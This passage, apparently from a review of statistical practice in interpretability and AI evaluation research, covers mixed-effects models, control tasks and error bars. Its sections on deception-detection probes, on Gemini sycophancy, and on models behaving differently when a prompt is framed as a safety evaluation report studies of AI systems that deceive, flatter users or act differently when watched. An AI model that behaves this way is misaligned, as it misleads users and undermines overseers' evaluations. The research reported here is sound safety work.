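*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind the control task, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone and not from the representations. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, reached 74% accuracy on the control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it would be the least selective method tested, although another check in the same paper suggested the opposite.

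*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a standard baseline. Some newer controls also account for grouping in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so comparing a probe with it accounts for differences between positions, much as a random intercept for position would. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5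 7B.

A control task is a baseline for one model and one dataset. Selectivity, like accuracy, varies across items, datasets and models, so it still needs an error bar that includes all three sources of variation.

### Logical validity and plausibility in ten models

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses a mixed-effects model. It studies syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Like people, language models tend to call an argument valid when its conclusion is true in the real world. The content effect measures this tendency as the average gain in accuracy when the conclusion's plausibility matches the argument's validity. It is 0 if plausibility has no influence on the model's answer and 1 if it fully determines the answer.

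For each model, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations when the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid". They computed a direction for plausibility in the same way and measured the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then tested whether more similar directions go with a larger content effect:

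`content_effect ~ prompt_style + similarity + (1 | LLM)`

The data were 57 combinations of ten models with up to six prompts each. Half of the prompts asked for an immediate answer and half for step-by-step reasoning. The slope for similarity was 0.557 (*p* = 0.017, 95% interval 0.10 to 1.01). The variance of the random intercept was 0.001, which Bertolazzi and colleagues took as a sign that the relationships were largely consistent across models.

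A random intercept can't show whether the effect of prompt style varies between models, and the published regression lacks the random slopes that could. The published scores show that it does vary. Asking for an immediate answer instead of step-by-step reasoning raised the content effect by 0.289 in Qwen2.5-14B but left it almost unchanged in Qwen3-32B. Averaging these differences over the ten models, using one prompt of each kind, gives 0.181 with a standard error of 0.027. The published regression gives 0.188 with a standard error of 0.016. The effect is clear either way, but its interval is twice as wide when the data are grouped by model.

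The slope for similarity is more fragile. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed similarity separately for each combination of model and prompt, so it can vary within a model, but they don't report how much it does. If it varied a lot, the 57 combinations would contain much more information than ten models. If it were nearly constant within each model, the regression would in effect fit a line to ten points. That would be hard to notice, because the near-zero variance makes the software treat combinations from the same model as almost independent.

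The intercept variance of 0.001 is also larger than it looks. The standard error for prompt style implies a residual standard deviation of about 0.06, or a variance of 0.0035, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.2. For a predictor that is constant within models, the design effect would be about 2. The published *p*-value relies on a normal distribution. Ten models would leave eight degrees of freedom, and a *t* distribution would then give *p* = 0.04 for the same slope and standard error. If the true variance between models were 0.002, which could easily go undetected with ten models, the standard error would rise to about 0.30 and *p* to about 0.10.

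The current slope mixes differences between models with differences between prompts within a model. A better regression would split similarity into each model's average and each prompt's deviation from that average. The coefficient for the average would be estimated from ten models in three families. The coefficient for the deviation would show whether prompts that bring the two directions closer also increase the bias in the same model.

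The paper supports its main claim with an intervention as well as the regression. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations changed its judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed its judgements of plausibility. In nine of the ten models, this worked on more than three-quarters of the examples in at least one layer.

### Probes for deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much each choice in building a deception probe matters. They gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell from the activations which instruction was in force. They trained 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The shares of variance in AUC were:

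| Source | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on which levels the researcher includes. In Gemma, the layers were 20, 25 and 31 of 42. Across all layers of one model, Cho and colleagues found AUCs from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best one. Including early layers would therefore probably have given layer a much larger share. Similarly, more varied instructions increase the share for instructions.

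The analysis also doesn't include the test dataset as a factor, although AUC with the default instructions ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten test datasets. The mean was 0.689 and the standard deviation 0.165, so if these datasets are a sample of the kinds of deception that matter, the 95% interval for the mean is 0.57 to 0.81. Anyone who wants to monitor a model would also need to know that the probe did worse than guessing on one kind of deception.

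Natarajan and colleagues conclude that no single probe suits every kind of deception, which in a mixed-effects model would mean a large interaction between instructions and test dataset. Their best single probe raised the mean AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The second figure is too high because they chose and evaluated the probes on the same data. But a further check suggests that the best probe does depend partly on the dataset. When they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance.

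Both halves came from the same dataset, so the check covers new items but not new datasets. A test on synthetic data is more relevant to new datasets. Probes designed for one kind of deception beat the default probe on that kind in 12 of 16 cases. A sign test that treats each kind of deception as one unit gives *p* = 0.08, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Which probing claims are most exposed

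Broad claims about layers are fairly safe. Researchers test every layer on the same items, so differences in item difficulty largely cancel, and the gap between the first layer and the best one is often large. The exact position of the peak is less certain. In the larger models that Cho and colleagues tested, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network, but in the GPT-2 models it was the last. A claim that a property peaks at a certain depth therefore needs a random slope for model. Picking the highest-scoring of many similar layers also adds selection bias.

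Comparisons of methods are more vulnerable to error, because the differences are often small and may depend on the dataset. Cho and colleagues compared logistic regression with a simpler rule, which checks whether an activation is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones. On TruthfulQA, the simpler rule's AUC was higher by an average of 0.007 across nine models. With models as the groups, the standard error is 0.002 and *p* is 0.02. But all nine models answered the same questions, so any feature of those questions that favours one method would recur in every model. The three GPT-2 models also account for two-thirds of the total difference.

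The same rule looks far better than asking the model for its confidence, if TruthfulQA is the only test. These are the results for Qwen2-7B, where P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct:

| Dataset | Simple rule on activations | P(True) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.929 | 0.477 | 0.452 |
| SciQ | 0.967 | 0.952 | 0.015 |
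| FEVER | 0.963 | 0.931 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.914 | 0.925 | −0.011 |

With datasets as the groups, the average advantage is 0.12 (95% interval −0.23 to 0.47). This average is not very useful because TruthfulQA differs from the other datasets by design. It makes more sense to treat question type as a fixed effect and report the results separately for each type. Cho and colleagues do limit their claim to questions that elicit misconceptions.

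Claims about transfer to new datasets are the most exposed. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on four other datasets, and they published the scores for six models. From those scores, the variance components can be estimated as shares of the total:

| Source | All four datasets | Without HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Test dataset | 79% | 25% |
| Model | 4% | 57% |
| Dataset × model | 17% | 16% |
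| Seeds | under 1% | 2% |

On HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers, the probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of their average because its format is so different. Including or excluding this one dataset of the four changes whether transfer seems to depend mainly on the dataset or on the model, so three or four datasets are too few to describe transfer in general. Seeds contribute almost nothing to the variation in either column, so a *t* test over seeds would make every one of these scores look precise.

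Two models outside that table, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, show the opposite problem. Their transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 between seeds, ten times the usual spread within a dataset. With three seeds, the 95% interval extends 0.50 on each side of the mean, which is too wide to distinguish excellent transfer from none. More seeds would help, but they would improve the estimate only for these models and datasets.

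The evidence is stronger for the remedy that Cho and colleagues propose, which is to train on several datasets together. It improved transfer in all eight models they tested, by an average of 0.17. With models as the groups, the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.29. The gain ranged from 0.003 in GPT-2 small to 0.41 in Mistral-7B, and each model's figure is an average over only three test datasets.

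Even within one dataset, changing the source of the text can affect results more than changing the seed. On CommonsenseQA, the detector for Qwen2-7B had an AUC of 0.957 when the researchers supplied the answers and 0.688 when the model generated its own, which is the situation a monitor for a deployed model would face.

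## Comparisons of statistical methods on language-model evaluations

Few interpretability papers compare statistical methods on the same data. Such comparisons are more common for behavioural evaluations, which score a model's answers instead of its activations. The comparisons show whether changing the method alters the estimate, its interval, its statistical significance or the ranking of models.

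### The wording of the prompt

An early example comes from GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked it to count how often "mango" appears in a random list of mangoes and peaches. They put the question either before or after the list. In other versions they replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", or raised the expected share of mangoes from 50% to 70%. Each accuracy comes from 500 new lists:

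| List length | Question first | Question last | Other words, question first | 70% mangoes, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |

With 20 items, moving the question to the end raised accuracy from 48% to 76%. The usual margin of error for the 48% is just 4.4 percentage points because it accounts only for the random choice of lists, so Ball and colleagues call it a lower bound on the real margin.

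The effects of these changes also varied with list length and model. A higher share of mangoes reduced accuracy on lists of 10 and 20 items but increased it on lists of 30. On lists of 15 items, putting the question last raised GPT-4's accuracy from 61% to 89% but lowered the older GPT-3.5's from 62% to 56%.

Two wordings are too few to show how much accuracy varies across wordings in general. If the standard deviation between wordings is 20 points, as these two roughly suggest, a study with ten wordings would have a margin of error of about 14 points, however many lists it used.

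Hardy and Kim (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They asked 16 models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with a measure of how much each teacher's students learned. They then fitted a model with crossed random effects to the squared errors. The prompt accounted for 2% of the variance and the choice of language model for 7%.

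The evidence that prompts matter little is weak, however, because the 95% interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%. The interaction of language model, prompt and transcript also accounted for 14% of the variance, and all the terms that include the prompt add up to about 24%. Changing the prompt therefore had little effect on the average error but changed which lessons a given model misjudged.

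Prompt wording can account for a small share of the variance and still make a large difference to average accuracy. The 28-point gap in GPT-4's counting accuracy between prompt wordings accounts for only about 8% of the variance in individual right-or-wrong answers, because answers to the same wording vary so much. With 500 answers per prompt, even a 2% share gives a design effect of 11.

### Averages over groups of unequal size

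*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK government's AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian mixed-effects models to evaluation results. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values were plausible beforehand.

In the worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The mixed-effects model estimated Claude's accuracy at 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). Both estimates were close to the raw averages.

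Extending the raw averages by 1.96 standard errors on each side gives 95% intervals of 0.44 to 0.50 and 0.83 to 0.85, almost exactly what the mixed-effects model gave. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the conventional standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals and could mislead readers, but this compares a standard error with a 95% interval. The difference was also significant under both methods, with a *t* of 27.3 in a *t* test and two Bayesian intervals that are far apart.

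The mixed-effects model did change the overall score, from about 0.78 to roughly two-thirds. The first figure is the average of all 8,025 answers, which is closer to the reasoning score because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by more than five to one. The model's estimate is midway between the two domain scores. Simply averaging those two scores gives nearly the same result, so the difference comes from how much weight each question receives.

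That weighting can change a ranking. Suppose model A scores 0.50 on coding and 0.80 on reasoning, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.75. With these numbers of questions, A leads 0.753 to 0.727 if every question counts equally, but B leads 0.675 to 0.650 if each domain does. Neither weighting is wrong, but a paper needs to state which one it uses.

The interval for the overall level is harder to defend. It spans the estimates for both domains, but its width depends heavily on the prior because two domains give almost no information about how much domains vary. The prior in this example puts about 95% of its weight on a standard deviation between domains below 0.2 in log odds, although the two domains differ by 1.8. The result is therefore not a reliable guide to a third domain.

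A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026), used the same software. It tested ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of single questions, a cluster bootstrap and Bayesian mixed-effects models on question-answering benchmarks and an agentic benchmark, in which models carry out tasks over several steps. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates of performance, which could make two models appear significantly different when they were not.

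The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its point estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The mixed-effects models' estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This matters because agentic evaluations are expensive, and the agentic dataset that Luettgau and colleagues describe has only ten repeats per task.

Partial pooling makes estimates from small samples more stable, whether or not they are close to the truth. A better test would compare these estimates with the result from a much larger sample. The study did find less bias with mixed-effects models on the question-answering benchmarks.

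### Intervals for the same questions and for new ones

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, is the largest of these comparisons. It evaluates 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). The paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of a similar kind. Questions are a fixed factor for benchmark accuracy and a random factor for generalized accuracy.

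An invented example shows how far the two can differ. A model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 100, so its average accuracy is 70%. The variance between questions is 0.04, and the average variance between repeated answers to one question is 0.17. The standard errors are:

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
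|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

More answers per question reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy toward zero. For generalized accuracy it can't fall below 0.014 without more questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar point estimates but different intervals. A common shortcut divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this gave intervals that were much too wide, because it counts differences between questions as error. The shortcut was valid for generalized accuracy, where running each question several times narrowed the intervals and a mixed-effects model narrowed them further. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized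 accuracy.

The mixed-effects model made the results more precise in this comparison but less precise in the brain-imaging studies. This is because the brain-imaging researchers had ignored variation between stimuli, while the simpler methods in the NIST study already allowed for variation between questions. The extra precision comes from additional assumptions about the data, so its reliability depends on how well those assumptions hold. NIST notes that the model has to be well specified, and that analysts can check some of its assumptions.

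The mixed-effects model also revealed differences between tasks that an average score would not show. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models scored about 83% on average. One task involves answering questions about a simple table, and the other involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. Performance on the table task varied more between questions, but the models answered repeated questions more consistently. On the logic task, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

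Two models can have the same average accuracy but differ in consistency. One might always answer the same 83% of questions correctly and always fail the others, while another has an 83% chance of success on every question. With three independent tries per question, the first model succeeds at least once on 83% of questions and all three times on the same 83%. The second succeeds at least once on 99.5% of questions but all three times on only 57%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives uncertainty estimates for measures of this kind, separating the noise of single runs from real differences between tasks.

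### Comparisons on the same prompts

When every model receives the same prompts, the grouping can affect a comparison between models much less than it affects an average. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, in eight Gemini models from three generations. The models answered 350 prompts with no safety instruction, a simple one or an elaborate one, and a language model scored the answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

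The study has 8,830 responses, or about 25 per prompt. The intraclass correlation for prompts is 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15, so the responses contain about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Keough concludes that the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, but that the direction of every main effect stays the same.

The main result is that the 2.5 generation was more sycophantic than the ones before and after it. A test that treats all responses as independent gave a statistic of 294, and one that ranks the generations within each prompt gave 243. Dividing 294 by the full design effect would have left 57. The two tests use different rankings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ignoring the grouping of responses by prompt did little harm here. A prompt that attracts flattery from every model raises the averages of all three generations,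 so most of its effect cancels when they are compared.

The design effect of 5.15 therefore applies to an overall average. The error in a difference between generations depends on the random slopes for prompts. Without a safety instruction, the 2.5 models scored 0.74 points higher than the 2.0 models (interval 0.64 to 0.85). Even if that interval were 2.3 times as wide, it would run from about 0.50 to 0.98.

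Smaller differences are less certain. Without a safety instruction, generation 2.0 averaged 1.90 and generation 3.0 averaged 2.01. That difference is about 2.1 standard errors if the responses are independent, but 0.9 if the full design effect applies. Which figure is right depends on the prompt-level differences between the two generations, which a paired analysis could measure.

The 350 prompts may not be independent either. Keough wrote ten examples for each of seven categories and had a language model generate the rest, so many prompts may be variations on the same few ideas. The intraclass correlation for prompts doesn't account for that similarity. A claim about how Gemini models respond to real users is therefore more uncertain than the corrected intervals show.

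Repeated measurements can also make a small study more informative. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) treats language models as the sampled population and compares monolingual and multilingual models on hate speech detection in two languages. Using a mixed-effects model, it reports significant differences between the languages even though the design had few units.

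An invented example shows how this is possible. Six models have the following accuracies in two languages:

| Model | Language 1 | Language 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 68% | 65% | 3 |
| C | 71% | 69% | 2 |
| D | 75% | 71% | 4 |
| E | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| F | 84% | 80% | 4 |

An analysis that treats the 12 accuracies as unrelated gives a difference of 3 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is far from significant. Adding a random intercept for model leaves the estimate unchanged but reduces the standard error to about 0.4, because the large differences in overall ability between models cancel. The difference is then significant. Whether the result extends to other language models still depends on how the researchers chose these six.

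### Too few groups to choose a method safely

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies several statistical methods to the same small dataset. The study tests whether a model behaves differently when the prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as neither. The pilot had 20 requests, each written in two paraphrases and presented in all three framings, with seven answers to each version, or 840 answers per model.

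The planned analysis was a logistic regression with cluster-robust standard errors instead of a mixed-effects model, because 20 requests are too few to estimate variance components well. The pilot's headline results come from an even simpler analysis that compares averages within each request. A mixed-effects model is planned as a check when there are 480 requests.

One question was whether further training had changed the effect of the evaluation framing in OLMo-3, an openly released model. The coefficient for this interaction was 0.48 for refusals and −0.99 for harmful compliance, meaning answers that help with a harmful request. The methods gave the following results, with 95% intervals in log odds:

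| Method | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust regression | *p* = 0.050, interval 0.00 to 0.96 | *p* = 0.025, interval −1.85 to −0.13 |
| Cluster bootstrap | *p* = 0.062 | *p* = 0.18 |
| Bayesian mixed-effects model | interval 0.39 to 0.94 | interval −1.80 to −0.51 |

The small change for refusals is about what we should expect with only 20 groups. Replacing the normal distribution with a *t* distribution with 19 degrees of freedom changes 0.050 to 0.065. The same correction for harmful compliance gives only 0.04, so it doesn't explain the 0.18.

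Burnat and Davidson attribute the larger change to how standard errors behave when the outcome is rare. The fully trained model gave 48 harmful answers, and 29 of them came from a single request. Each bootstrap sample can include that request several times or not at all, which makes the standard error very unstable. The coefficient kept its sign in 99.5% of the bootstrap samples, so a *p*-value based on signs alone would be about 0.01. The published *p*-value of 0.18 also accounts for each sample's standard error. Neither value is very reliable with so few harmful answers.

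The mixed-effects model's results look more conclusive than they are. Its intervals are narrower partly because it has a random intercept for each request but no random slopes. Its coefficients also describe a typical request instead of an average over requests, which usually moves them further from zero on the log-odds scale. The midpoint of its interval for refusals is 0.67, compared with 0.48 in the regression.

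Changing the judge affected the study's conclusions more than changing the statistical method did. With the original judge, three of four other models differed significantly from OLMo-3 in how the evaluation framing affected harmful compliance. When Burnat and Davidson rescored the answers with a safety classifier from another company, only one of the four did. Both judges scored the same answers to the same requests, so accounting for grouping by request could not have revealed that the results depended on the judge.

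Larger datasets provide more data for estimating random effects. *DEPART* (2026), a study of why language models do better in some languages than others, covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It uses random effects for interactions such as model by language, because fixed effects for hundreds of combinations would overfit. It also includes a random slope for fertility, the average number of tokens per word, so that the effect of fertility can vary by model.

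The other predictors have no random slopes, partly because adding more slopes did not improve predictions for languages left out of the fit. This check is useful when the aim is prediction, but it doesn't guarantee valid significance tests, because a slope that improves predictions only slightly can still widen the interval for a fixed effect.

### What applies to patching

The evidence about grouped prompts applies most directly to interpretability experiments, because a patching study with one template has the same weakness as a counting test with one wording. The size of the wording effect doesn't apply, because wording may change an internal effect more or less than it changes accuracy.

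Patching studies usually test every head on the same prompts, so the difference between two heads can be estimated much more precisely than either head's average, as in the comparison of Gemini generations. But if two heads perform the same function, each in different sentence formats, the difference between them varies by template, and the grouping of prompts by template matters again.

Luettgau and colleagues had only two domains, and their results show that an interval can depend on the prior when there are few groups. An analysis of four language models would have the same problem. Boguraev and colleagues tested their fixed effects by refitting the statistical model without each term and comparing the fits. The usual *p*-values for this test assume many groups, so they are least reliable for claims about differences between the four language models, such as the effect of model size.

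The clearest difference between evaluations and patching experiments is that evaluations use sampled answers. NIST's intervals narrowed when the researchers ran each question several times, but repeating a patch on the same prompt pair gives practically the same number. Partial pooling therefore probably helps less in patching experiments than it does with single right or wrong answers, which give little information about a question's difficulty. Patching experiments also usually need no judge, because the researcher calculates the logit difference directly.

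Most patching effects are also continuous, so they avoid some of the problems of yes-or-no outcomes. Effects of 0.3 and 0.4 remain distinguishable even if neither changes the model's answer. When researchers report success rates instead, rare outcomes can cause the same instability as in Burnat and Davidson's data. In the Pythia run where exchanging the best head succeeded on 99.4% of 1,000 prompt pairs, only six pairs failed. If all six came from one template, the failure rate in each bootstrap resample of templates would depend almost entirely on whether it included that template.

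## Barriers to use in safety research

Government evaluators in Britain and the United States now fit mixed-effects models to benchmark scores, but few interpretability researchers fit them to patching results. Some researchers may have reason not to, because they care about only one model or worry more about wrong causal assumptions than about small samples. Others face practical obstacles, since most language models have no alternative training runs, the usual software averages over prompts, and conference rules don't require a particular kind of error bar.

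### When the claim is about one model

Variation between pretraining seeds is irrelevant to a safety team that studies one deployed system. Trott uses two terms from psychology to distinguish studying one model from generalizing: idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for generalizations. Trott accepts that an idiographic study doesn't need to generalize, so mapping a circuit in one model can be enough.

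Trott argues, however, that interpretability as a field is nomothetic, because its researchers hope to find circuits that recur across models. If circuits do recur, a finding about one model saves work on the next. If they mostly don't, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", a phrase Trott quotes from Chris Olah and colleagues.

Trott also considers the objection that automated tools will soon search every new model for circuits, so nobody will need to extrapolate between models. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models similar, if only to describe what the tools find. That need matters more to a scientist than to a safety team, which can run the tool on its own model. But the team also has to trust the tool, and the evidence that it works comes largely from other models. Any claim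 that the tool is reliable is therefore about a population of models, even if the tool's latest result concerns only one.

Even for one model, the prompts are still a sample. Suppose a team patches a component to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and the patch works on all 1,000 test prompts, 100 from each of ten scenarios. With no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate p that is compatible with the data at 95% confidence solves

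(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If the 1,000 prompts are independent, p is 0.3%. If success depends entirely on the scenario, the team has only ten independent trials, and p is 26%. A mixed-effects model can't determine which figure is closer to the truth, because data without failures has no variation to estimate. The team needs more scenarios, or a good argument that an untested scenario would behave like the tested ones.

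### Bias and unstated causal assumptions

Some researchers think the field has a more basic problem than imprecise averages. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers use causal language without stating their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result supports a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

- The patched components include every pathway that contributes to the behaviour.
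- Patching does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- The chosen measure, such as the logit difference, reflects the property of interest.

A large patching effect doesn't establish any of these. It could, for example, pass through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They take the idea from econometrics, where authors customarily state the assumptions behind a causal estimate.

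Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation measure, such as the faithfulness of a circuit, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three others did so with caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them all, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is.

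In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. They saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The ten-paper audit is therefore better evidence about missing sections, despite being smaller. The coders also found that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used validation measures in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Under the stricter rule, this substitution was least common in papers on activation patching (two of seven) and occurred in all six papers on sparse autoencoders. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26.

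In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them. They placed both on a ladder with three rungs. Associational evidence shows that two things occur together, interventional evidence shows that changing one changes the other, and counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. They judged a claim too strong if its wording belonged on a higher rung than its method. For example, patching is interventional, but they placed the phrase "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung because it implies that no other circuit would do.

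The audit covered 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 that could be scored, 53.5% were worded too strongly, or 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused. The rate was highest in circuit discovery papers, averaging 64% per paper. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing these figures as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, because the figures measure how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the results are correct.

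The annotators were language models, with some human checking. Seven of them classified the same claims, and the share each judged too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the claim's rung. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the 53.5% figure in an interactive session with human oversight, but gave 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt.

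This audit's data are also grouped, because one paper contributes several claims. Joshi and colleagues therefore resampled whole papers and obtained a 95% interval of 44 to 63%. That interval doesn't include variation between annotators. The seven annotators' rates average 51%, and treating the annotators as a sample too gives an interval of roughly 38 to 65%.

Neither interval accounts for a possible mistake in the codebook that all the annotators used. The codebook places "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something. Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. If the checklist is right, the audit counted some ordinary probing claims as too strong, and adding papers or annotators would not correct the error.

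The same applies to a patching study. Suppose a head has a true average effect of 0.10, but patching it also activates a dormant pathway that adds 0.04 in every run, so the experiment measures an effect of 0.14. In the worked example, five seeds and ten templates gave a standard error of 0.055. At that standard error, a 95% interval would still contain the true effect about 89% of the time. If more seeds and templates cut the standard error to 0.02, the interval would contain it only 48% of the time. A mixed-effects model gives a more accurate interval for the measured effect of 0.14, not for the true effect of 0.10.

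Bias is a good reason to state causal assumptions, but variance still matters. If the extra pathway were active only in some sentence formats, it would appear as variation between templates. A researcher can also use the mixed-effects model to test an assumption by removing the head in two ways, such as setting its output to zero and replacing it with its average. The model would include the method as a fixed effect with a random slope for template. A clear difference between the methods would show that at least one of them does more than remove the head's contribution.

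The two concerns also overlap. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching estimates an average over a distribution of prompts, so a causal claim is incomplete until the researcher specifies that distribution. Their list of common gaps includes concluding that a mechanism works beyond the tested prompts, which is partly a sampling problem.

Some researchers prefer to avoid claims about mechanisms altogether. Neel Nanda and others propose judging interpretability by its success on practical proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it carries over to the real goal, and they point out that probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed on new kinds of data. Teams that rely on proxy tasks also face the sampling problem, because a monitor's score on a proxy task is still an average over a limited set of scenarios.

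### Few models come with several seeds

The main obstacle to claims that go beyond one model is a lack of training runs. A company that has trained a frontier model has little commercial reason to train a second copy with another seed. Even the Pythia suite, which was built for scientific use, has only one copy of each model, because training with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, or $400,000 per seed (*Pythia*, 2023).

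Van der Wal and colleagues later added seeds to the smaller Pythia models, but stopped at 410 million parameters because of limited computing power. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained another 18 small models with three architectures. Together with two older collections, these are the main options:

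| Collection | Sizes | Runs | Range for the true standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | one size of BERT | 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 times the estimate |
| Pythia | five, from 14M to 410M | 10 at each size | 0.69 to 1.83 times |
| Parc | 130M to 169M | 6 of each architecture | 0.62 to 2.45 times |
| Open-GPT2 | about 120M and 350M | 5 at each size | 0.60 to 2.87 times |

The last column gives 95% intervals under the assumption that run effects are normally distributed. Even with ten runs, the estimate of how much runs vary is quite uncertain.

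Michaelov and colleagues used the same six seeds for all three Parc architectures, and models with the same seed saw the same text at each step. Seeds are therefore crossed with architectures, and a random intercept for seed can represent the shared order of the data. However, each run lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work in which several kinds of circuit emerged in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, so the Parc runs may end before some circuits have formed.

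Trott also recommends OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers value them for the checkpoints saved during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, sampled about 20 checkpoints from each of several models, including OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. But a model's checkpoints all come from the same training run, so they show how a circuit develops, not how it would differ in another run.

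Where models trained with different seeds already exist, analysing them can take little computation. Trott analysed attention in 36 training runs at 16 checkpoints each, or 576 networks, on a 2022 laptop. Patching takes more computation, but not much for small models. A forward pass needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The 1.44 million head exchanges on the final checkpoints of He and colleagues' ten Pythia-160M runs therefore take about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations at 20 tokens per prompt, which a data-centre graphics processor can perform in minutes. Training one of those models took roughly 30,000 times as many operations.

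Seeds may matter less for studies of behaviour than for patching. Michaelov and colleagues found that the probabilities their 18 models assigned to words had correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even between architectures. But ten Pythia runs with similar accuracy on the indirect-object task differed greatly in the effect of their best attention head.

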